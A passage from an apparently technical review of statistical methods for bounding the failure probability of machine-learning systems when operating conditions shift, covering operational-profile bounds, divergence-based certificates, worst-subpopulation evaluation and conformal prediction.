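Matching by zip code also leaves differences within each area, such as time of day and type of street. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) instead compared accidents under matched conditions, using 2,100 accidents of automated vehicles and 35,113 of human-driven ones. Automated vehicles were less likely to have an accident in most of the matched scenarios. However, the automated group included cars with driver assistance, which still have a human driver, so the result is not specific to driverless cars.

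### Simulated tests

Simulators can supply rare scenes cheaply and in any proportion, but they add a mismatch that weights cannot remove. Weights can correct for how often fog occurs, but not for a wrong test result when the network recognises a signal in simulated fog that it would miss in real fog. Simulated images may also differ from anything a real camera produces, in which case no density ratio exists between the simulated and real distributions.

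Researchers usually check simulators using measures other than failure rates. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a literature survey, counts 107 studies that compare sensor data or perception, 96 that compare the car's behaviour or path, and only 34 that compare safety outcomes such as collisions. It also counts 23 that report no metric. A simulator can reproduce a car's path well on ordinary trips and still give the wrong rate of rare failures.

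An assessor can measure the difference directly by running some scenarios both in simulation and in reality. With $N$ simulated tests and $m$ pairs, all drawn from the profile, a standard estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}O_i^{\text{sim}}+\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(O_j^{\text{real}}-O_j^{\text{sim}}\right).$$

The first term estimates the failure probability in simulation, and the second estimates the difference between that and the real failure probability. The sum is right on average even if the simulator is poor.

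Suppose 0.8% of 100,000 simulated runs fail, and 1,000 scenarios are run both in simulation and in reality. Six of these scenarios fail in both, nine fail only in reality and one fails only in simulation. The correction is 0.8 percentage points, which doubles the estimate to 1.6%, with a standard error of 0.32 points. The 1,000 real runs alone would give 1.5% with a standard error of 0.38 points, so using the simulator improves precision about as much as 475 more real runs would. It helps only because simulation and reality disagree less often than the system fails in reality. If they had agreed on all 1,000 scenarios, the correction would have been zero, but the system could still fail only in reality in up to about 0.3% of scenarios.

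## What a changed mix of conditions does to the bound

Bishop and Povyakalo derive an upper bound for a system that has passed every test but faces a different mix of conditions in use. They assume that the assessor has listed the demand classes and that only their frequencies differ between test and use.

### From a clean run to a bound

Let class $i$ have $n_i$ tests, a frequency $p_i$ in use and an unknown failure rate $q_i$. The chance that every test passes is the product of $(1-q_i)^{n_i}$ over the classes. As with a single class, the assessor rejects any combination of failure rates that makes this chance less than $\alpha$. The bound is the largest value of $\sum_i p_iq_i$ among the remaining combinations.

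Finding that value exactly takes a computer. Bishop and Povyakalo simplify the problem by replacing $(1-q_i)^{n_i}$ with $e^{-n_iq_i}$, which is never smaller, so they keep every combination that the exact method keeps and a few more. The condition for keeping a combination becomes

$$\sum_i n_i q_i \le \ln(1/\alpha).$$

The left side is the number of failures to expect in the tests, and at 95% confidence the right side is about 3. The remaining combinations are therefore those with at most three expected test failures. One expected test failure in class $i$ corresponds to a failure probability of $p_i/n_i$ in use, so the worst combination puts all three in the class where this ratio is largest:

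$$q=\max_i\left(\frac{p_i}{n_i}\right)\ln(1/\alpha).$$

The earlier test set has 9,900 daytime and 100 night pictures, but the system works at night half the time. The ratio for night is 0.5/100, so the bound is 1.5%, about twice the 0.76% from the effective sample size.

Bishop and Povyakalo describe the reasoning as filling bins. Each class is a bin that can hold at most $p_i$, because at worst the system fails on every demand in the class. The assessor starts with the class that has the fewest tests relative to its use and fills its bin until the bin is full or the three expected failures run out. Anything left over goes into the next bin. The short formula assumes that the first bin never fills up, which is true if its class has at least $\ln(1/\alpha)$ tests (three at 95% confidence, five at 99%).

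If the test mix matches use, $p_i/n_i$ is $1/N$ for every class and the formula reduces to the usual $\ln(1/\alpha)/N$. Otherwise, the usual bound is multiplied by the largest density ratio of any class. The set of remaining combinations doesn't depend on the profile, so a single clean run supports bounds for every profile. A supplier could calculate a bound for each country it sells to, and all of them would hold simultaneously with 95% confidence.

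The same formula applies to a system that runs continuously, with failure-free hours or miles in place of tests. Suppose an automated fleet drives 275 million miles without a death, driving 10% of those miles at night. If the fleet later drives 30% of its miles at night, the 95% bound on its fatality rate rises from 1.09 to 3.27 per 100 million miles.

An earlier method, from *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002), used changes in how often each segment of a program's code runs to rescale reliability bounds. The method helps little with an ordinary image classifier, which runs essentially the same code on every picture.

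### A fiftyfold rise in the rarest class

Bishop and Povyakalo's example has 3,000 failure-free tests over five classes of demands. The rarest, class 3, rises from 0.2% to 10.2% of demands, and class 5 falls by the same ten percentage points. The last column shows the formula's result for each class separately, and the largest entry is the bound.

| Class | Tests | Share in tests | Share in use | $p_i/n_i\times\ln 20$ |
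|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% | 0.0010 |
| 2 | 540 | 18.0% | 18.0% | 0.0010 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% | 0.0509 |
| 4 | 720 | 24.0% | 24.0% | 0.0010 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 0.0008 |

When the test and operational profiles match, the 95% bound is 0.001. After the change, the formula gives 0.051 and the exact calculation gives 0.040. Class 3 now makes up 10.2% of demands. A system that fails on 39% of class 3 demands has a 5% chance of passing all six tests in that class, and 39% of 10.2% is 4.0%, which matches the exact figure.

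Another way to read the formula is as a count of the tests that are still relevant. Dividing the 3,000 tests by the largest density ratio, 51, gives about 59. A sample of 59 demands in the new proportions would contain six from class 3 and about 24 from class 5. The assessor has enough tests for this sample but can't assemble a larger one in the same proportions, because it already uses every class 3 test. The other 2,941 tests don't improve the new bound. Miller and colleagues suggested discarding such tests in 1992 without justifying the advice, and Bishop and Povyakalo provide the justification.

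They also criticise a rival formula by Ehrenberger, $\ln(1/\alpha)\sum_i p_i^2/n_i$, which equals $\ln(1/\alpha)$ divided by the effective sample size. It gives 0.0060 for this example, though the paper prints 0.0021, apparently because it omits the factor $\ln(1/\alpha)$. A system that fails on 30% of class 3 demands would have a 12% chance of passing the six tests and would then fail on 3.1% of demands in use, five times Ehrenberger's bound.

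### How cautious the bound is

The formula never falls below the exact bound. Its simplification makes the result 27% too high when the worst class has six tests, and much less when that class has more. Ignoring the size of the bin can cause a larger error. With a single test in class 3, the formula would give 0.31, although a class that makes up 10.2% of demands cannot add more than 0.102. A calculation that respects the bin sizes gives 0.103.

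The exact bound is also pessimistic because it assumes that all remaining failures lie in the worst-tested class. The actual effect of a change in mix depends on how much the failure rates differ between classes. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports failure rates for two models on two sets of reading-comprehension questions. GPT-4o failed on 9% of one set and 45% of the other, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 10% and 16%. If the harder set grows from 10% to 90% of use, GPT-4o's failure probability rises from 13% to 41%, but Sonnet's rises only from 11% to 15%.

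In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, three language models vote on which hazard statements apply to a chemical. With the share of chemicals that have a single statement fixed at 20%, the estimated failure probability was between 3.6% and 6.2%. Letting that share vary from 5% to 35% widened the range only to 2.9–6.7%.

This may explain why experiments on errors in the profile disagree. Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo (2020) review several in *Reliability Assessment of Service-based Software under Operational Profile Uncertainty*. Musa found that in 99.4% of the configurations he studied, the error in the estimate was less than a fifth of the error in the frequencies. Others found a clear effect, and in one case the error in the estimate grew in proportion to the error in the profile. After a test run with no failures, all the observed failure rates are zero, so the assessor can't tell whether profile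 errors matter much for this system, and the safe course is to assume they do. Pietrantuono and colleagues object that such caution makes verification longer and more expensive than an accurate assessment would.

A more practical restriction for neural networks is that the result requires a run without failures. An assessor who has seen failures can instead use a standard method, which calculates a Clopper-Pearson bound for each class and adds the bounds, weighted by the new frequencies. With five classes, each bound needs 99% confidence for the total to have 95%. Applied to the failure-free run above, this method gives a bound of 0.060 instead of 0.040, about 50% higher.

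### Extra tests for an uncertain profile

An assessor who expects the frequencies to change can prepare for it before testing ends. Suppose class $k$ could be more common than expected by up to $\Delta p$. Bishop and Povyakalo's rule is to add

$$\Delta n_k=N\,\Delta p$$

tests in that class, where $N$ is the original total. The class then has $N$ times its highest possible frequency in tests, so its ratio $p_k/n_k$ cannot exceed $1/N$.

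In the example, an uncertainty of ten percentage points requires 300 extra tests. The table gives the formula's bound for a ten-point rise in class 3 and for the same rise in whichever class does the most harm.

| Extra tests | Class 3 rises | Worst class rises |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| 300 in class 3 | 0.0010 | 0.0023 |
| 300 in every class | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |

Three hundred tests in class 3 cancel the effect of the original change. Class 1 is then the weak point, because it has only 234 tests and could rise from 7.8% to 17.8% of demands. Bishop and Povyakalo print a bound of 0.0022 for that case, but their formula gives 0.0023. Adding 1,500 tests across all the classes protects the original bound even if several classes rise together. If the original profile was right, the same 1,500 tests spread in the original proportions would have lowered the bound to 0.0007.

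A log of use is the obvious source for the uncertainty $\Delta p$. If a class appears twice in 1,000 randomly logged demands, the 95% upper limit on its frequency is 0.63%, or 0.43 points above the observed share. With 3,000 tests planned, the rule adds 13 to that class. The two 5% risks of error add up to at most 10%, so the final claim has at least 90% confidence. A log covers only the kind of use it came from, so it can't provide a limit for a new market.

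Bishop and Povyakalo also suggest a simpler policy of running a minimum number of tests for every class. With 50 very rare classes and a minimum of five tests each, this adds at most 250 tests to the 4,600 needed for a bound of 0.001 at 99% confidence. They call the extra effort "fairly modest", but the protection is also modest, because five tests out of 4,600 are enough for a class only while it makes up no more than 0.11% of demands. Tolerating a rise of ten percentage points in any of the 50 classes would take 23,000 extra tests.

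Very rare classes matter less than the increase in their frequency suggests, unless the target is very low. Bishop and Povyakalo warn that if a class expected once in a million demands could occur once in 10,000, the bound might rise a hundredfold. A rise that large requires millions of tests and an original bound near $10^{-6}$. If the original bound is 0.001, a class that occurs once in 10,000 demands can add at most 0.0001 to it.

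Sometimes the assessor knows only that no class will exceed some frequency $p_{\max}$. To support a target bound $q_t$, every class then needs

$$n_i=\frac{p_{\max}}{q_t}\ln(1/\alpha)$$

tests. For five classes, a target of 0.001 and a limit of 50%, that is 1,498 tests in each class and 7,490 in all, compared with 2,996 by the same formula when the profile is certain. Without any limit, $p_{\max}$ is 1 and each class needs 2,996 tests of its own, as if it were the whole of the system's use.

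### Changes that the class frequencies do not reveal

The bound protects only against shifts between the listed classes, so the choice of classes can hide a change completely. Suppose the assessor in the five-class example had merged classes 3 and 5. Together they make up 50.2% of demands both before and after the change, so the formula would still give 0.001. Merging classes can only lower the bound or leave it unchanged, which gives a developer who wants a low bound a reason to list few classes.

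A change inside a class has the same effect. Suppose 150 of the 1,500 tests in class 5 were in rain, and the system fails on 1% of rainy demands and on no others. The system has a 22% chance of passing all 150. If rain then spreads from a tenth of the class to six-tenths, while the class still makes up half of all demands, the system fails on 0.3% of demands, three times the bound. If the assessor had listed rain in class 5 separately, the formula would have given a bound of 0.6%.

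An unlisted class has no term in the formula, so it does not affect the bound. Concept shift can turn some of the 3,000 passes into failures, so the assessor would no longer have a failure-free run.

### Updating the profile during use

Padding relies on a guess about the future made before release. The alternative is to count demands once the system is in use and recalculate. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (Haensel, Adriano and colleagues, 2020) proposes this for automated cars, where every vehicle in a fleet reports its counts to a central profile. If class $i$ had $o_i$ demands so far and the fleet reports $u_i$ more, the class's new frequency is $o_i+u_i$ divided by the new total.

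For the failure rates they use Laplace's rule of succession. If every failure rate was equally likely before testing, then after $t_i$ clean tests the expected rate is $1/(t_i+2)$. The expected failure probability is

$$\sum_i \frac{p_i}{2+t_i}.$$

Summed over the five classes above, the expected failure probability is 0.0016 before the change and 0.014 after it. Multiplying this probability by the probability and severity of a hazard, such as a burst tyre, gives the risk. Both figures are averages over what the assessor believes, so they are not comparable with a 95% bound. If all five classes are treated as one, the same 3,000 clean tests give an expected failure probability of only 0.0003. This is because the method assigns each class an expected failure rate of 50% before testing, and each class needs its own tests to bring that rate down. Finer classes therefore raise the estimate even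 when use hasn't changed.

To minimise the expected failure probability, Haensel and colleagues make $t_i+2$ proportional to the square root of $p_i$, which gives rare classes more tests than proportional allocation would. Class 3 would receive 67 of the 3,000 tests instead of six. After class 3's rise to 10.2%, the expected failure probability would be 0.0026 instead of 0.014, and Bishop and Povyakalo's formula would give 0.0046 instead of 0.051. The bound for the expected profile would increase from 0.0010 to 0.0014, which looks worth accepting for anyone unsure of the profile.

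Haensel and colleagues simulated a fleet that moved from one city to another, with 200 classes of driving situation and about 1.8 million initial tests, and compared three policies for adding tests. The first policy ran as many tests as the risk limit required, which meant almost none in the first city, many during the move and few again as the new profile settled. The second ran a fixed 200 tests per cycle and kept the calculated risk below the limit at first but not to the end. The third combined the two, which kept the risk lower and corrected sudden rises faster. The stated limit of $10^{-4}$ makes sense only for the probability of failure after a tyre bursts, because bursts are so rare in the simulation that the full risk could never come near it. The calculated risk is also a poor guide to accidents if the classes are wrong. Haensel and colleagues acknowledge that their classes are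 fixed, that they assume a uniform failure rate within each class, and that an unforeseen event appears only as an empty class with almost no probability.

Adding new counts to old ones also makes the profile slow to change. Suppose the log holds 100,000 demands from the first city, 0.2% of them in class 3, and the fleet then meets 10,000 in the second city, where the share is 10.2%. The combined share is 1.1%. Bishop and Povyakalo's formula would give a bound of 0.0055 for that share, about a ninth of the bound for the second city.

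Pietrantuono and colleagues model the class frequencies with a Dirichlet distribution, which has one parameter per class, and add each class's new count to its parameter. They model each failure rate with a beta distribution, updated in the same way with counts of passes and failures, so the method works whether or not any tests fail. In their example, 4,000 requests to a web service fall into five classes, and five requests fail, two of them in the first class. If 10% of requests fall in the first class and 40% in the third, the expected failure probability is 0.26%. Swapping those two shares raises it to 0.52%.

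One way to handle a changing profile is to run several versions of the Dirichlet model, each with a different length of history, and use whichever best predicted the latest counts. In one simulation, the profile changed moderately after 800 requests. The version without history predicted better than the one with history for roughly the next 5,000 requests, after which there was little difference between them.

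The experiment covered five language-processing services, with 500 tests before release. When the profile changed by about 30% and then stayed fixed, 2,500 further requests cut the average error in the estimated failure probability from 2.4 to 0.5 percentage points. Part of that gain must come from having more results, and the experiment doesn't separate that part from the rest. When the profile changed again during use, by about 70%, the average error was 5.4 points with the full history and 1.9 with the selected history. For one service, the selected model's estimate was still 9.4% when the true figure was 2.9%. Each result comes from a single run. All of these services failed on at least 2% of requests, which gave enough failures to learn from. The failures were also easy to detect from the services' replies, whereas a camera system in use rarely has an oracle.

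Counting classes without an oracle can also be difficult. *More Agents, More Reliable?* groups chemicals by their number of hazard statements, which is part of the answer the system should find, so sorting a log of real requests would need a substitute such as molecular size. The problem is worse for a car that counts trips with a pedestrian by its own detections, because each pedestrian it misses makes the class look rarer and lowers the recalculated risk when it should rise.

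## Worst-case bounds when input frequencies change

The bounds in the previous section depend on a list of demand classes and miss any change inside a class. An assessor can do without the list by assuming only that the deployment distribution lies within a stated distance, the radius, of the test distribution. The distributions within this radius form an ambiguity set. A certificate bounds the failure probability for every distribution in the set, so it also covers shifts towards conditions nobody has named, but it has to allow for the most harmful shift in the set.

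### Two coins

Let $P$ be the test distribution and $Q$ the deployment distribution. An f-divergence compares them through the density ratio $Q(x)/P(x)$:

$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_x P(x)\,f\!\left(\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\right).$$

Here $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. Setting $f(t)=\tfrac12|t-1|$ gives total variation, $(t-1)^2$ gives chi-squared and $t\ln t$ gives Kullback-Leibler.

For images, the sum has far too many terms to calculate, but failure is a yes-or-no event, which makes the problem much smaller. Let $q$ be the failure probability under $P$ and $z$ the failure probability under $Q$. Sorting all inputs into two groups, failures and successes, can never increase an f-divergence. Two coins that land on "failure" with probabilities $q$ and $z$ are therefore at most as far apart as $P$ and $Q$. The two distances can also be equal. If $Q$ makes every failing input $z/q$ times as likely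 and every other input $(1-z)/(1-q)$ times as likely, it is exactly as far from $P$ as one coin is from the other. The worst case is then the largest $z$ that satisfies

$$q\,f\!\left(\frac zq\right)+(1-q)\,f\!\left(\frac{1-z}{1-q}\right)\le\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the radius. The images and the network have dropped out, and only $q$ and $\rho$ remain. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, use the same reduction to a coin toss for a related problem.

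For total variation with radius $\delta$, the condition becomes $z-q\le\delta$, and for chi-squared with radius $\rho$, it becomes $(z-q)^2\le\rho\,q(1-q)$. A limit $B$ on the density ratio gives $z\le Bq$, because if no input is more than $B$ times as likely as before, the total probability of failure can't grow by more than a factor of $B$. The Kullback-Leibler condition has no closed-form solution for $z$, so the assessor solves $z\ln\frac zq+(1-z)\ln\frac{1-z}{1-q}=\rho$ numerically for the root above $q$.

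| Distance | Radius | Worst case | $q=0.001$ | $q=0.0001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | $\delta=0.01$ | $q+\delta$ | 0.011 | 0.0101 |
| Density ratio | $B=5$ | $Bq$ | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| Chi-squared | $\rho=0.1$ | $q+\sqrt{\rho q(1-q)}$ | 0.011 | 0.0033 |
| Kullback-Leibler | $\rho=0.05$ | numerical | 0.023 | 0.013 |

Even these small radii can dominate the worst-case bound when the failure rate is low. A total variation of 0.01 means that one input in a hundred has been swapped for another. If all the swapped inputs are failures, a failure probability $q$ of 0.001 becomes 0.011. Testing ten times as much, to bring $q$ down to 0.0001, barely lowers the total variation bound and lowers the Kullback-Leibler bound by less than half. To keep the worst case within $2q$ when $q$ is 0.001, the radius can be at most 0.001 for total variation or chi-squared and about 0.0004 for Kullback-Leibler.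 By contrast, limiting the density ratio to 2 keeps the worst case within $2q$ for any $q$.

The same shift can give different certificates depending on the distance used to measure it. Suppose night scenes rise from 1% to 2% of use and nothing else changes. The total variation is 0.01, the largest density ratio 2, the chi-squared distance 0.0101 and the Kullback-Leibler distance 0.0039. With $q=0.001$, the certificates are 0.011, 0.002, 0.0042 and 0.0049, respectively. The actual failure probability could reach 0.002 if every failure happens at night, so the density-ratio certificate is exact and the others are two to five times too high. They are higher because their ambiguity sets also include shifts that make a much rarer kind of scene many times more common.

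However, a limit $B$ on the density ratio has to hold for every kind of input, including the rarest. In Bishop and Povyakalo's five-class example, one rare class would raise $B$ to 51. If deployment includes any input that the test could not produce, the density ratio and the chi-squared and Kullback-Leibler distances are all infinite, but total variation stays finite. A total variation limit of $\delta$ allows a share $\delta$ of completely new inputs, and the worst-case bound counts all of them as failures.

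### Adding the sampling error

The assessor doesn't know $q$ and has to use an upper confidence bound on it. If the assessor used the observed failure rate instead, every formula in the table except the one for total variation would give a worst case of zero after a run with no failures. The worst case rises with $q$, so the certificate is correct whenever the bound on $q$ is correct. For example, 2,995 tests without a failure give $q\le0.001$ at 95% confidence, and the table's third formula then gives a worst case of 0.011, at the same confidence, for every distribution in its ambiguity set.

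That confidence assumes that the radius is correct. If the radius is an estimate, the assessor has to divide the permitted error between the radius and the bound on $q$. An assessor who wants 95% confidence overall can allow 2.5% for each. The bound on $q$ then rises from 0.0010 to 0.0012, and the radius has to be a 97.5% upper limit on the true distance. The change to the bound is minor, but the change to the radius can be much larger, and choosing a radius is already hard.

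### Certificates for black-box models

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, calculated certificates of this kind for large networks. They measure distance by the Hellinger distance, defined by

$$H^2(P,Q)=1-\sum_x\sqrt{P(x)\,Q(x)}.$$

The distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no inputs in common. Like total variation, it stays finite when some deployment inputs are new. The certificate compares distributions over inputs paired with their correct answers, so it also covers concept shift, treating a familiar input whose correct answer has changed as new.

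For yes-or-no failures, their bound simplifies to

$$\left((1-\rho^2)\sqrt q+\sqrt{\rho^2(2-\rho^2)(1-q)}\right)^2,$$

provided that $\rho^2\le1-\sqrt q$. Weber and colleagues derive it from a geometric argument that treats distributions as vectors, but it equals the exact answer to the two-coin problem. Nobody can improve on it without assuming more about the network or the shift. With $q=0.001$ and a radius of 0.1, it gives 3.0%. Even with $q=0$ it gives 2.0%, so no amount of testing could support a lower figure at that radius.

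The method works for any loss with a known maximum, such as a cost that depends on how serious an error is, and uses only the average and variance of that loss on the test data. Earlier certificates required the network to be smooth in a way that is hard to verify for large models. Without that requirement, Weber and colleagues could certify EfficientNet-B7, an image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They also certified networks on CIFAR-10 and two collections of text. They believe their ImageNet bounds were the first useful ones at that scale.

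All these certificates hold with 99% confidence. Weber and colleagues split the permitted error between a bound on the average loss and a bound on its variance. This is wasteful for yes-or-no failures, because the variance is $q(1-q)$, so a bound on the average, $q$, also bounds the variance. After 3,000 tests without a failure, their bound on the average would be 2.5% at 95% confidence overall, compared with 0.1% from the Clopper-Pearson method. With a radius of 0.1, the formula above turns these figures into worst-case bounds of 8.7% and 3.0%. The finite-sample formula as printed also seems to lack a term, because at a radius of zero it returns the observed error rate with no allowance for sampling error.

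Weber and colleagues tested how cautious the certificates are by generating 100,000 random changes to the mix of classes in CIFAR-10 and in Yelp, a collection of reviews. Some changes removed classes or added unseen ones. The certificates held, but with a clear gap between them and the actual error rates. Random changes rarely produce the worst case, and a certificate for a given radius also covers every other kind of shift of that size.

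The certificate can be far above the actual failure probability, as the cats-and-dogs example shows. The German mix lies at a Hellinger distance of 0.28 from Tester 1's pictures, on which the network failed 6% of the time. The certificate for that distance is 36%, but the failure probability is 9.3% for the German mix and would be only 15% for a customer with nothing but dogs. The certificate depends only on $q$ and $\rho$, so it doesn't account for the network getting most dogs right.

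In another experiment the certificate was quite tight. Weber and colleagues coloured the handwritten digits 0 to 4 green and 5 to 9 red, and trained a network to tell the two groups apart. The network learned to rely on colour, so it failed when they swapped the colours. They then tested it on mixtures of original and swapped digits. If the network gets every original digit right and every swapped digit wrong, the formula gives exactly the share of swapped digits, which is also the error rate. The match is close because this shift moves probability directly from digits the network gets right to digits it gets wrong, which few real shifts do.

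An assessor using the method still needs to know the distance between the test and deployment distributions. Weber and colleagues describe estimating this distance from data as largely an open problem.

### The worst subpopulation

*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) uses an ambiguity set that is easier to explain to a doctor or a regulator than a chi-squared radius of 0.1. The set contains every subpopulation that makes up at least a share $g$ of the test population. If deployment consisted only of one such group, its inputs would be at most $1/g$ times as common as in the test population. This is the density-ratio set with $B=1/g$. A failure probability of 0.001 could therefore rise to 0.005 in a group that makes up a fifth of the population.

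If the assessor places no other restriction on the groups, the worst one contains every failure and just enough successes to reach the required size. Hardly any real group looks like that. Li and colleagues therefore define groups by core attributes, such as age or weather. A group can favour rainy nights, but it cannot pick out the rainy nights on which the network fails. Here is an example with invented figures:

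| Conditions | Share of tests | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Night, rain | 2% | 10% |
| Night, dry | 8% | 2% |
| Day | 90% | 0.1% |

The overall failure probability is 0.45%. The worst tenth of the population consists of all the night scenes and has a failure probability of 3.6%. If the worst tenth could be made up of any inputs, its failure probability would be 4.5%. For the worst twentieth, the two probabilities are 5.2% and 9%.

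The calculation can also start from a permitted failure probability and find how large a group must be to guarantee that the network meets it. If the permitted probability is 1%, the network meets it in every group that is defined by these conditions and makes up at least 39% of the tests. Li and colleagues use this threshold as a certificate of robustness. A high threshold is a poor result because even large groups could exceed the permitted failure probability.

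With real data, nobody knows the failure rate for each combination of attributes. Li and colleagues train a second model on part of the test data to predict the loss from the attributes. On the rest, they find the group with the highest predicted loss and correct the prediction by the average difference between predicted and actual losses in that group. They then swap the parts and average the results. The confidence intervals assume a large sample and widen as the group gets smaller. The method is poorly suited to very reliable systems, because if the test data contained no failures, the second model would predict none and the final estimate would be zero.

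One worst-case evaluation compared four models that predict doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,788 patients. A simple linear model did about as well as the other three, both on average and in the worst groups. But in the worst 5% of patients, all four had prediction errors up to six times the average, which doctors who saw only the average would not know.

A second experiment compared four networks that classify land use in satellite images. On images from before 2014, all four were right about 60% of the time. A network built on CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned pictures, had the best worst-group estimates, although another network had the lowest average loss. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP network was right 56% of the time and the others 51% to 53%. For images from Africa, the figures were 38% for the CLIP network and 31% to 33% for the others. The method chose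 the right network without seeing the later images, which is evidence that it can rank networks. An assessor who needs a limit on the failure probability would also want to know whether the estimated worst case held for the new images.

### Holding part of the distribution fixed

People's behavior can shift while the population stays the same. For example, one hospital may order a blood test more often than another for similar patients. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) presents a method that lets the assessor choose which variables may shift and which must keep their distribution. The method then searches for the group on which the model performs worst within those limits. This removes irrelevant worst cases, such as a much older population when the question is about blood tests.

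They examined a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, with data from one hospital's emergency department. Doctors there ordered a certain laboratory test for 11% of patients, compared with 23% at a second hospital with similar patients. Among groups with a 23% ordering rate at the first hospital, the one where the model performed worst made up 39% of patients. The model's estimated accuracy in this group was roughly its actual accuracy at the second hospital.

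This is more direct evidence than most certificates have. But Subbaswamy and colleagues chose the group size using the second hospital's ordering rate, so the experiment supports the estimate only when the size of the shift is known. The experiment also covers only two hospitals, both in the same health network.

The model's accuracy fell most in groups where test orders had little to do with who had sepsis, so it would do worse in a hospital that tests nearly everyone than in one that tests selectively. Subbaswamy and colleagues suggest that reviewers could turn such findings into warning labels. They also note that the method, like any re-weighting, cannot cover events missing from the data, so emergency-department records can't show how the model would perform in intensive care.

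The inventors of the earlier estimator claim that it cancels small errors in the second model, but Li and colleagues dispute this. The estimator does seem to cancel them, although the published proof may have gaps. Its cut-off for the worst group minimises the quantity being estimated, so a small error in the cut-off has almost no effect, and the correction term offsets small errors in the predicted losses.

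### From one new site to many

A supplier may want a guarantee for hundreds of hospitals where it has never tested its model. Najafi, Mahdizadeh Sani and Farnia (2025), in *Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts*, treat each site as a random draw from a distribution over sites. Every site keeps its data private and reports only the model's average loss.

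Their first result assumes that new sites come from the same distribution as the old ones. Suppose a supplier tests a model on 10,000 inputs at each of 100 sites, and at every site fewer than 3% fail. By their formula, at most about 20% of new sites will have a failure probability of 5% or more, with 95% confidence. The bound is this loose despite a million tests because the supplier has seen only 100 sites and because the formula holds for all failure limits at once. If the supplier fixed one limit in advance and knew each site's exact failure probability, the rule for clean runs would give 3%.

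Najafi and colleagues then allow the mix of sites to shift, for instance towards rural hospitals, within a stated f-divergence. Each site either exceeds the limit or doesn't, so the coin formula applies to sites as it does to inputs. A chi-squared radius of 0.1 would raise the 20% to 33%. According to Najafi and colleagues, the sampling error in their certificates vanishes as the number of sites and the amount of data at each grow, but the allowance for the shift remains.

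### Prediction sets that stay valid

A developer can keep failures below a chosen rate by changing the system's output, rather than bounding how often a fixed system fails. Conformal prediction changes the output by returning a set of answers, such as "3 or 8" for an unclear digit. A failure then means the right answer is missing from the set.

The developer scores some labelled calibration examples by how badly the model rated the right answer. With 999 examples and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 900th smallest score. For each new input, the system returns every answer that scores no higher than the threshold. If the new input comes from the same distribution as the calibration examples, this set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time. This holds even for a bad model, though its sets will be large. The 90% is an average over possible calibration samples as well as inputs,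 so it is a weaker guarantee than a 95% confidence bound on the failure probability.

In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) extended conformal prediction to a known covariate shift by weighting each calibration score by its density ratio. They tested it on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, using 5,000 random splits of the data. Without a shift, intervals with a 90% target contained the right value 90.2% of the time. An artificial shift reduced this to 82.2%, and weighting by the true density ratios raised it to 90.8%. Coverage with weighting varied more between splits than coverage without a shift, because weighting reduces the effective sample size.

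The new input also receives a weight, which is a problem when the permitted failure rate is low. The earlier test set has 9,900 daytime pictures and 100 night pictures, but the system works at night half the time. A new night picture therefore has a weight of 50 out of a total of 10,050, or 0.5%. If the permitted failure rate is 0.1%, the threshold becomes infinite and the system has to return every possible answer, which satisfies the guarantee but is useless.

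The developer rarely knows the density ratio. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) replaces the single known shift with a declared family of shifts and gives prediction sets that keep their coverage for every shift in the family. Later research addresses weaknesses of the weighted method. Wang and Goel (2026), cited in *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026), propose clipping the weights when they are unbounded. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) concerns the coverage provided by a particular calibration sample, which is what a developer with only one sample needs to know.

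Cauchois and colleagues do not require the developer to know the direction of the shift. They ask for coverage under every distribution within an f-divergence ball, and show that the developer only has to raise the threshold. The new threshold comes from the coin formula in reverse. For a 90% target and a chi-squared radius of 0.1, the failure rate on the calibration distribution must be low enough that the worst case is 10%. That rate is 3.9%, so the developer sets the threshold at the 96.1st percentile of the scores. (Cauchois and colleagues define chi-squared with an extra factor of one half, so they would call this radius 0.05.)

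If the developer underestimates the shift, coverage falls gradually. With the same threshold and a true radius of 0.2, a large calibration sample would still give coverage of at least 87.5%. Strict targets require much more data. To keep the failure rate below 0.1% at a radius of 0.1, the developer must set the threshold at roughly the 99.999th percentile, which takes about 102,000 labelled examples. With fewer examples, the system must again return every possible answer.

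## Worst-case bounds when inputs themselves change

Suppose a railway replaces its cameras, and every picture from the new cameras is redder by an amount a person would hardly notice. No new picture has exactly the same pixel values as an old one, so the test and deployment distributions have no inputs in common. The f-divergences from the previous section are then infinite or at their maximum, and certificates based on them cannot rule out that the network fails on every input. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far inputs move.

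### The cost of moving probability

Let $\pi(x,x')$ be the amount of probability that a plan moves from input $x$ to input $x'$, and let $d(x,x')$ be the distance between the two. The plan has to start from the test distribution $P$ and end at the deployment distribution $Q$. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest such plan:

$$W(P,Q)=\min_{\pi}\sum_{x,x'}\pi(x,x')\,d(x,x').$$

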